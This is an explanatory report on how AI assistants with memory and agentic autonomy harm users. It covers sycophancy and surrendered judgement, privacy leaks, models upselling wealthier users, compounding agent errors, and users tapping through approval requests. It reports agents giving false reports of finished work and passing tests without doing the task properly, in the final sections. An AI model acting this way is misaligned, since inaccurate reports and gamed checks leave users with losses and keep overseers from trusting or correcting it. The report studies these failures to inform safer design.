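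- Reality distortion means that the assistant may leave the user with false beliefs. A severe case confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgement distortion means that the user hands over moral judgements, for example by asking whether she is a good person. It is severe if she does this systematically.
- Action distortion means that the user hands over decisions or actions that should express her values, such as how to end a relationship. It is severe if this covers many decisions in different parts of her life.

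Reality distortion includes the delusional spirals described in the previous section, and the other two are forms of surrendered judgement. The ratings measure only the potential for each distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values. To protect privacy, the researchers read model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in severe form in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. These averages include software work, which made up about 40% of use and rarely raised the problem. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions.

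The share of conversations affected differs from the share of users affected. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, someone with 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one case. But cases probably cluster among a small number of people, which would mean far fewer users have one, though those who do may have many.

The accuracy check was also lenient. On a four-level severity scale, Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the check gives little assurance about the severe cases. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

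In the summaries, some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude supplied it, along with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. Most conversations involving false beliefs escalated, but most of those involving moral judgements and actions stayed at the same level while the user kept returning with the next decision. A reviewer who looks only for escalation would therefore miss much surrendered judgement.

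In 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 that week, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted them and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The figure is probably an underestimate, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell Claude. If the assistant proposed the message and the user sent it, the case belongs under "advised". An agent with access to the user's messages could send it for them, and the case would then belong under "acted".

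### Why users approve, and why the rise is hard to explain

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, and these signs often included regret. A thumbs-down therefore tends to come late, after the user has noticed the harm.

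Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, as it does with sycophancy. But when the researchers had a standard reward model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite the problem, replies that took over the user's judgement became neither much more nor much less common. Ordinary training of this kind may therefore have little effect on how often such replies occur.

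In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, which doesn't fit a simple effect of the release. People also brought more personal topics to Claude, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rate rose within those topics as well.

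The rate may have risen because users became more comfortable confiding in Claude, or because different people started leaving ratings. It could also rise because better models make fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about errors and 20 involve surrendered judgement, a rate of 2%. If better models halve the complaints, the same 20 conversations are among 750 and the rate rises to 2.7%, although nobody has become more dependent. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it isn't evidence that newer models caused more harm.

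### Relief from loneliness

Many users say that companions help them. Agarwal and colleagues found that emotional support was the benefit reported most widely across the roles they studied, and they cite other research in which companions reduced loneliness. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which some users credited a companion with easing their suicidal thoughts. Someone with nobody to call at three in the morning may be much better off with a companion than with no conversation at all, which may be the realistic alternative, even if she is somewhat dependent on it.

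Evidence of lasting benefit is weaker. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being, though a conversation can still relieve loneliness for a short time.

The effect of heavy use is particularly hard to establish. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), with 981 people and over 300,000 messages. They measured four outcomes, including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, which they scored from 1 to 5. But the participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so comparisons between heavy and light users weren't randomised.

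If heavy users are lonelier at the end of such a trial, the chatbot may have kept them from other people, or lonely people may have had more reason to use it. Adjusting for how lonely each person was at the start helps, but it doesn't account for changes during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly limit some regular users to, say, ten minutes a day and compare them with others whose use isn't limited.

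## How memory and personal data change the harms

After six months of evening conversations, an assistant with memory has a detailed record of a user's life. Connected accounts add her emails, appointments and purchases. The assistant can then skip questions she has already answered. But the same information can lead it to agree with her too readily or recommend a more expensive flight, and can reach the wrong people.

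### What a product saves

An assistant's memory is made of notes that software extracts from the conversation, such as "The user is vegetarian". According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this extraction can happen after each message, as in ChatGPT, or at the end of a session, as in Claude.

The simplest design puts every stored statement in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message. Other designs insert only some of the statements. One method converts each statement and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then inserts the statements whose numbers are close enough to the question's. Another has a second model pick the statements that seem relevant.

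Users can't always see what information an assistant can use. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, introduced in February 2024, kept a log that users could read and edit. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to refer to all past conversations (Ireri, 2025, *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*), so the log may no longer show everything it can use. OpenAI turned memory on by default for free users outside the European Union, and Google also turned it on by default in Gemini, though OpenAI and Anthropic let users keep a project's conversations separate from the assistant's general memory.

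Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what an assistant has already saved from it. Suppose an assistant reads an email from a user's fertility clinic and saves "The user is having IVF" to its memory. If she later disconnects her mailbox, the assistant can't fetch more mail, but the saved statement remains. Claude Duet would keep it until she reset the memory or deleted her account, according to Help Net Security.

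A developer could record where each statement came from and, when a user disconnects an app, offer to delete the statements that came from it. That would work for the IVF note, but less well for a conclusion such as "The user is short of money", which the software may have drawn from two emails, a calendar entry and a remark in a chat.

### Profiles that increase agreement

Sycophancy comes largely from training, but a user profile gives the model more to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured this with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot provided for the study as they normally would, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without each student's data.

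The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without user data | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
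| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile only summarised the history, but it had a much larger effect than the history on three of the models. Jain and colleagues suspect that this was due more to the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile than to the facts in it. If they are right, a developer could remove much of the problem by rewording that instruction.

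Some of the effect of a long history doesn't depend on what it contains about the user. When the researchers replaced the students' conversations with unrelated ones of the same length, sycophantic answers still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because that model produced gibberish with many of the long texts and the researchers had to exclude those cases. They also built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research, since they couldn't test the memory in commercial products.

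*Recalling Too Well* (2026) supports the finding about profiles. In its tests, users expressed a misconception in one conversation and asked about it later. Models with a memory system deferred to the misconception more than models that received the earlier chats in full. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, which turns chats into stored notes. One likely reason is that extraction leaves out what the assistant said. If a man claims that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant corrects him, the system may store only that he "believes antibiotics cure colds", without the correction that appears in the full chat.

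*PersistBench* produced far higher rates, but Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately used a search procedure to select the combinations of memories and questions most likely to make models fail. A typical failure would be recommending mounted animals for a lodge because a stored note says the user considers taxidermy honourable. They also gave each of 18 models three attempts at every question and counted a failure if any answer was sycophantic. The median failure rate was 97.8% by that measure and about 87% with a single attempt. Single-attempt rates ranged from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 99% for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 76%.

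The control is more informative than those totals. Five of the models answered the same questions with memory switched off, and their failure rate averaged about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the judging model could see the stored beliefs and may have marked some chance agreement as deference. An investigator can run the same check on a real incident by repeating the user's question with and without her profile. If the bad answer appears only with the profile, memory belongs in the record as a capability the loss depended on.

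Starting a new conversation may not give someone in a delusional spiral a fresh start, because a stored note that the user "is under surveillance by his neighbours" can reintroduce the belief. Ireri reports that the complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges that ChatGPT's memory built up a psychological profile that kept him engaged. No court has tested that claim, and Ireri accepts that a causal link would be hard to prove.

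Developers can switch memory off, but they can also change how a model uses a stored belief. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model ignores the memory, limits its influence, updates it or uses it, as the question requires. Pulipaka and colleagues told models never to treat a user's opinions as fact. That helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick kept agreeing with users at high rates.

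### The wrong audience

Shane Mac, a start-up chief executive, had two Grok Bot agents. He named one "Personal CFO" and let it read his bank accounts. The other, "Chief of Staff", was linked to his company's Slack. According to Mint, an employee then alerted him to a message in a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of building work on his house, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

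Mac says the agent confused chat groups with similar names after an ambiguous instruction, and that the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. He had set up the agent for personal finances and believed he had kept it separate from the company Slack. The published account doesn't establish how it could post there.

The agent had read-only access to his bank account, which stopped it from moving money but did not limit where it could send what it read. Read-only access to a bank account carries the same risk of disclosure as full access, though users may easily take "read-only" to mean "safe".

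Mac would presumably have sent the balances to an accountant or a mortgage lender, but seeing them could get his employees talking about his pay or the company's health. The central idea of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is that a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. This also explains why it was harmful for Muse to share a seller's address, even though buyers sometimes need one.

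A developer can't prevent an assistant from revealing private information by giving it a list of forbidden facts. The talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* describes a model that wrote an email to a group of people buying presents for one another. The email told everyone to keep their gifts a surprise, but it also listed what each person was getting. No developer would think to put gift ideas on a list of sensitive data.

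*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on the theory. Models write messages for ten invented people, such as a request to a financial adviser or a doctor, and have an average of 147 remembered facts about each person. Each message should include only the facts its recipient needs, such as income for the adviser and blood pressure for the doctor. GPT-5 decided which facts suited each message while playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the test counts only the facts on which all three agreed.

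The model attempted each task five times. For each fact that didn't belong in at least one message, they checked whether the model ever revealed it in a message where it didn't belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
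| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The leak rates measure the share of facts leaked so far, not the share of messages that contain a leak, so they rise with use. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few messages has therefore learned little about the next forty. Models also leaked different facts when they repeated the same task, so a task that produced a safe message once may not do so the next time.

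GPT-4o leaked least, but it also left out more than half of what the recipients needed. Instructions to protect privacy had a similar drawback, because models tended to share everything or nothing. Still, GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures, so protecting privacy doesn't always make a model less useful. The models usually picked the right subject but made mistakes about which details to share. For instance, a model writing to a landlord about the user's finances might rightly include their income but also reveal a gambling debt.

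The test is harsher than conditions in many products because the model received every fact each time, while software that selects memories would withhold some. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticises the published data because many memories make sense only alongside others and a large part of the labels is missing. Some labels may be missing deliberately, since the designers left disputed cases unlabelled.

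Training can raise or lower the leak rate. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of the facts after 48 tasks, and training aimed at contextual judgement kept the rate below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it include personal details that weren't asked for, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

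An assistant shared with a partner or a team can also leak information to a user who shouldn't see it. *PiSAs* (2026) tests agents that serve several people and counts these leaks. Much of the leaked information was needed for the task, so a check for relevance would have let it through.

An approval request that showed the channel's name would have protected Mac most. Claude Duet's approval requests do show the recipients, but a hurried user might still approve the wrong group if two have similar names. Displaying "34 members, including your employees" would help more than displaying the name.

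### Dearer options for wealthier users

Personal data can also work against the user even if the assistant never shares it. The data can bias the assistant's own recommendations, whereas the tactics described earlier came from sellers. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco, ran 325,000 trials on 13 models. Each model had to recommend five flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200, so only its choices could vary, not the prices.

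The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex. They differed in finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, each of which had two possible values. Every Alex made the same requests. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users.

With access to the full profile, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest overall gap between wealthy and poorer users. On average, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122 a month. For doctoral programmes, the gap reached about $3,800 a year with one of the Qwen models. Newer or larger models weren't reliably better or worse. GPT-5.5 had a smaller flight gap than GPT-5, but GPT-5-mini's was smaller still.

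Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with recommendations made without personal data, flights were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poorer users. Insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for poorer users.

A more expensive recommendation doesn't necessarily harm wealthy users, who may well prefer a direct flight or a plan that covers more, but it is harder to defend when the user has asked for the lowest price. When asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The models seldom mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

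If an agent bought the more expensive ticket after such a request, the purchase would be unauthorised and the extra cost would be an identifiable loss. Mireshghallah, who also worked on this study, objects in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal". Giving a price limit, such as "under $200" for a flight, worked better than asking for the "cheapest" option. It almost eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

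Hiding the user's job didn't help. The table gives the difference in recommended monthly insurance premiums between wealthy and poorer users.

| Model | Full profile | Job hidden | Finances hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $171 | −$14 |
| GPT-5 | $191 | $210 | −$1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $317 | −$9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $246 | −$3 |

Even with the job hidden, the model could still see the financial part of the profile, which describes wealth directly, whereas a job only hints at it. The gap may have grown because of how the researchers built the profiles. They combined every value with every other, so half of the wealthy users had hourly or entry-level jobs. Hiding these jobs removed a sign that the users were not wealthy. In real life, wealthy people more often have well-paid jobs, so hiding the job might not widen the gap, but there is no reason to expect that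 it would close the gap.

This can happen even if the user hasn't filled in a profile. In another version of the test, the agent had access to an inbox of invented emails, including a tax message that mentioned $847,000 in capital gains. Opus 4.8 produced a flight gap of $248 when it could open only two of the ten emails, compared with $59 when it could open all ten. The researchers think that models limited to a few emails opened the financial ones first, and that reading the rest of the inbox weakened the effect. A memory system might strengthen it again by reducing a large inbox to a few statements, one of which could be "The user is wealthy". This is a guess, because the researchers didn't test long-term memory.

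No real people took part in the study. It measured the average price of five recommendations, and a user who saw all five could still pick the cheapest. The danger is greater with an agent that chooses and pays by itself. GPT-5-nano found the financial details in the profiles but barely used them, so access to such details doesn't always affect a model's recommendations much.

### Whether personal data makes a model more persuasive

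An assistant that knows a user's worries could in principle choose the argument most likely to persuade her. This harms her only if it persuades her to do something that leaves her worse off, such as buying a subscription she can't afford. How much more persuasive the personal data makes the assistant is disputed.

The best-known figure comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites as showing that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of being persuaded to about 64%. According to *Successive Training Stages*, the comparison was with a persuader that had no personal data. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes GPT-4, given demographic information, outperforming human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison, it combines the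 effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4, and can't show how much the data contributed.

Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum, some of them tailored to facts that another model had inferred from people's posting histories. Ireri reports that the tailored arguments were up to six times as persuasive as those written by humans. The forum's users hadn't known about the experiment, and after they protested, the researchers didn't publish it, so the finding has had little outside scrutiny.

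Comparing tailored AI messages with untailored ones is a fairer test. Ireri cites one experiment in which tailored messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential. *Sensed but Not Told* cites large studies which found that tailoring had little benefit over a strong general message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in its second study but not in its first, and messages personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant with outdated notes about its user might therefore be less persuasive than one with no notes.

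*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation, so reviews can't yet settle whether it makes models more persuasive. The evidence suggests that tailoring a single well-written message to a few personal facts adds little, at least in politics and charity. This is much weaker evidence about assistants with memory, because the experiments used demographic data, personality scores or about a hundred posts, whereas an assistant may have a year of what a user has confided and many chances to raise the same subject.

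Memory can also change what a model presents even when nobody intends to persuade the user. In another part of their study, Jain and colleagues had the students rate explanations of political topics. Giving the model a student's history made no difference on average. But when the model's picture of a student's politics was very accurate, its explanations matched those views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A student might then mistake her own opinion for a neutral account.

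### Memory that prevents harm

An assistant can also harm users by forgetting what they told it. Suppose a woman mentioned in January that she has a severe peanut allergy, and in June asks for a satay recipe for one. An assistant without memory gives her a standard recipe with peanuts, and she will probably notice. An agent that orders her dinner without remembering the allergy is more dangerous, because she may not see the ingredients. Muse took guests' allergies into account when it looked for restaurants for Shalini Dinesh's son's party, which shows how useful such details can be when an assistant applies them to a relevant task.

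*PersistBench* includes 100 questions that require the model to use something it has stored. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to do this properly in 2% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 4% and GPT-4o in 53%. GPT-4o also had one of the lowest rates of bringing irrelevant memories into an answer, at 13%, probably in part because it made little use of any memories. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 18%, so a model can reliably use the memories it needs and still usually leave out irrelevant ones. Opus 4.5 was still sycophantic in most of the tests designed to provoke sycophancy.

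Filtering memories before they reach the model can reduce their misuse, but it can also remove helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues required stored statements to be very similar to the question, irrelevant use of memories fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. A note that a user "carries an adrenaline pen" bears little similarity to a request for satay, though it may be the most important stored fact about her. Having another model choose the memories caused a smaller rise in these failures, from 19% to 27%, but it cut irrelevant use only to 31% and left sycophancy almost unchanged.

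A long conversation can also keep an assistant from using a useful memory. GPT-5.2 failed 26% of a set of these questions when they were asked alone and 46% when related conversation came first. Someone who spends ten minutes planning a menu before asking for the recipe may therefore be less safe than someone who asks right away.

The case for remembering is stronger when a user has been in crisis before. A user tells the assistant in March that she has been thinking of killing herself, and in May asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous. The question alone could come from a careful parent checking a label, but the earlier conversation gives the assistant reason to ask how she is and direct her to help. Similarly, a note about a user's past anorexia could stop the assistant from writing them a diet plan.

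Privacy rules may remove these notes. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information such as health details, according to Ireri, who complains that the company doesn't define "sensitive" precisely. Such a rule lowers the risk that a diagnosis turns up in an email to an employer, but it could also keep the assistant from remembering the allergy or the crisis. *PersistBench* used invented profiles, so it can't show how many injuries either remembering or omitting such details would prevent.

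A developer could let the assistant use such notes only to decide when to ask a question or withhold an answer, and have separate software block them from outgoing messages. Users would also need an easy way to delete the notes, since someone who recovered two years ago may not want a crisis message every time she asks about a headache.

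## How longer unattended work changes the harms

An assistant with memory can work on one errand for weeks. Suppose the Lisbon traveller asks hers to watch fares for the first week of March, and it saves the dates as the first week of May. It makes no further mistakes, but after three weeks of checking fares every morning, it books a bargain within her budget for the wrong month.

In a chat, a user can often notice a mistake in the first reply. An assistant working unattended takes more steps, so it has more chances to go wrong, and the user notices mistakes later. The delay can turn a harmless mistake into a loss. If the assistant books the wrong hotel on Friday night with 24 hours' free cancellation, and the user doesn't check until Monday, the deadline has passed and she can't get her money back.

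### How errors add up

At the 1% error rate used earlier for a 20-step errand, again with independent errors, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A job of 1,000 steps has the same 37% chance of success only if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. An agent whose jobs become ten times as long must therefore cut its error rate per step to about a tenth to succeed as often as before.

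Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks, which changes how many tasks an agent completes. If half of an agent's 100-step errands are easy, with 99.9% of steps succeeding, and half are hard, with 98.1%, the average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes about 90% of the easy errands and 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports such clustering with GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. An agent that has handled restaurant bookings well for months may still fail every time at an insurance claim.

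Many wrong steps do the user no harm, since an agent that searches for the wrong airport can search again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions that agents took with Claude, and Claude itself rated only 0.8% of them as irreversible. If each action independently had that chance, a run of 100 would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action, though it would usually be something the user wanted. Nearly half the actions were software work, in which people can often restore an earlier version, so an agent that handles someone's mail and shopping probably takes irreversible actions more often.

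Checking its work can make an agent much more likely to finish a long task correctly. If an agent catches and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 82%. But a check that relies on the same wrong information won't find the mistake. If an agent booking a trip has saved the wrong dates, comparing each fare with those dates won't reveal the error, but comparing the dates with the traveller's original message will.

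### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's best-known measure shows how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. Neither horizon is the time a model can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

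METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, would succeed 50% of the time on tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long and 80% of the time on tasks 27 minutes long. If failures came at a constant rate over the length of a task, the 80% figure would have been about 93 minutes. The much lower estimate suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length. But long tasks go better than a constant rate would predict: a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives a success rate of about 40% on tasks 9 hours 38 minutes long, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate.

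Even an 80% success rate is far too low for paying bills. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This is more likely to mean that the curve is inaccurate at 99% than that the model is unreliable on anything longer.

A longer 50% horizon doesn't guarantee a longer 80% horizon. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That difference may be noise, and METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If that continues, success on tasks of any fixed length will keep improving. But users who give each new model a longer job may still see as many failures as before.

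The figures for Opus 4.5 are out of date because METR has since added tasks and corrected a statistical mistake. Newer models are harder to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

Two reanalyses show that time horizons are still uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, so a small change in a model's success rate could change it a lot. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts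 raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. Horizons are therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to how long a job someone can safely give a model.

These tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve on work that a computer can check, but were weaker on work that required judgement. For example, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing a present or wording a letter to a landlord also has no automatic test, so models may be improving less at personal errands than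 their progress in coding suggests.

Using figures from inside OpenAI, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on the company's ordinary work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is one commentator's reading of a few months at one company, but it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

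### Whether reliability keeps pace

Time horizons reflect both a model's ability and its consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as handling refunds and booking changes. Each model attempted every task five times.

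Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in three attempts out of five scores 0.04. They also reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the tools and, after each agent finished, asked it how confident it was.

Overall reliability improved only slightly in 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, so newer agents fail less often, but their remaining failures are almost as hard to foresee as those of older agents. Many models handled faulty tools well but still gave different results when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

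The results on confidence matter most for unattended work, because an agent should stop and ask when it is likely to be wrong. Newer models' stated confidence matched their overall success rate better, but on the general tasks it was no better at distinguishing successes from failures, and for some models it was worse. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence after every errand is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from the reported confidence which errands failed.

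Newer models broke fewer rules in customer service, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a user may not notice until the bank statement arrives. A language model judged the violations, and the two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do. But the practical conclusion of Rabanser and colleagues doesn't depend on the exact scores. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its drafts, yet unacceptable if it works alone.

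### How oversight thins

Approval requests are supposed to catch the remaining mistakes, but according to Help Net Security, Anthropic concedes that on Claude Duet "too many requests teach people to tap through them".

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone approving a payment from her own account.

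Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject a plan because they want a different one, but the gap suggests that they read one substantial question more carefully than many small ones. An assistant booking travel could therefore ask once about the whole booking, with dates, total price and cancellation terms, instead of at every click.

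Experienced users also switch approvals off more often. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before then, so the increase doesn't prove that individual users became more trusting.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That works for a programmer at her screen, but someone whose agent books travel overnight can't step in. She may approve actions automatically, as the programmer does, without supervising them.

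Anthropic's remedy is an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

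Fewer approvals could therefore make users safer if the check works as well on personal errands as on code. This is uncertain, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product. It is also easier to recognise the harm in a command that wipes a database than in a dinner reservation that conflicts with the user's plans.

### Work begun without a request

When a dot does background research, it starts work that nobody requested. An automated check then has less evidence of whether an action matches the user's intent, because there is no request to compare the action with.

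The read-only limit reported at the launch prevents a dot from buying, sending, cancelling or deleting anything on its own initiative. If it misreads something, the result is only a mistaken suggestion until the user acts on it, much as in a chat. For example, a dot that wrongly concludes that a television qualifies for a price-match refund might suggest a claim to the user, but it would not send one to the shop on its own.

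The read-only limit doesn't stop the dot from reading a letter from a clinic that the user would have left out of any task. It also doesn't stop wrong conclusions from influencing later work, or text planted in an email from shaping the dot's suggestions. Once the user accepts a suggestion, the dot is no longer in read-only mode, and her protection depends on the usual approvals. If the first five suggestions are sensible, she may accept the sixth without reading it.

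OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its workspace agents for businesses, which by default need human approval for actions that change something. When Duet works in the background, it can presumably take any action that its ordinary approval rules let it take without asking.

### False reports of finished work

A user who wasn't watching the agent work often has only its report of what happened. For example, a woman asks her agent to submit a travel insurance claim by midnight on Friday. The insurer's website times out after the last click, but the agent reports that it has submitted the claim. If she had been watching, she would have seen the error page and tried again. On Monday she learns that the insurer has no claim from her and that the deadline has passed.

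This loss required both the failed submission and the false report. The report came later, so the working scheme places the incident under "advised", with "acted" as a secondary category and unattended work as the capability involved. Someone who classified the incident by the website failure alone would miss the point when she could still have saved the claim.

An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. The model generates its report from its record of the job, and that record may not show that the last page failed to load. An agent can also pass a test without doing the work properly. METR flags possible cases of this in its own runs and has several people review them before it publishes a result, but nobody does such a review for a household errand. METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic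 tests.

A user can't easily tell which of an agent's reports are false. If an agent fails at ten of a hundred errands and detects half of those failures, it reports 95 errands as finished when only 90 are. To find the five unfinished ones, the user would have to check all 95, which could use up much of the time she had saved. It would be better for the agent to attach evidence from outside its own record, such as an insurer's confirmation email, and mark the errand as unconfirmed when none arrives.

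### What carries over from developers' tests

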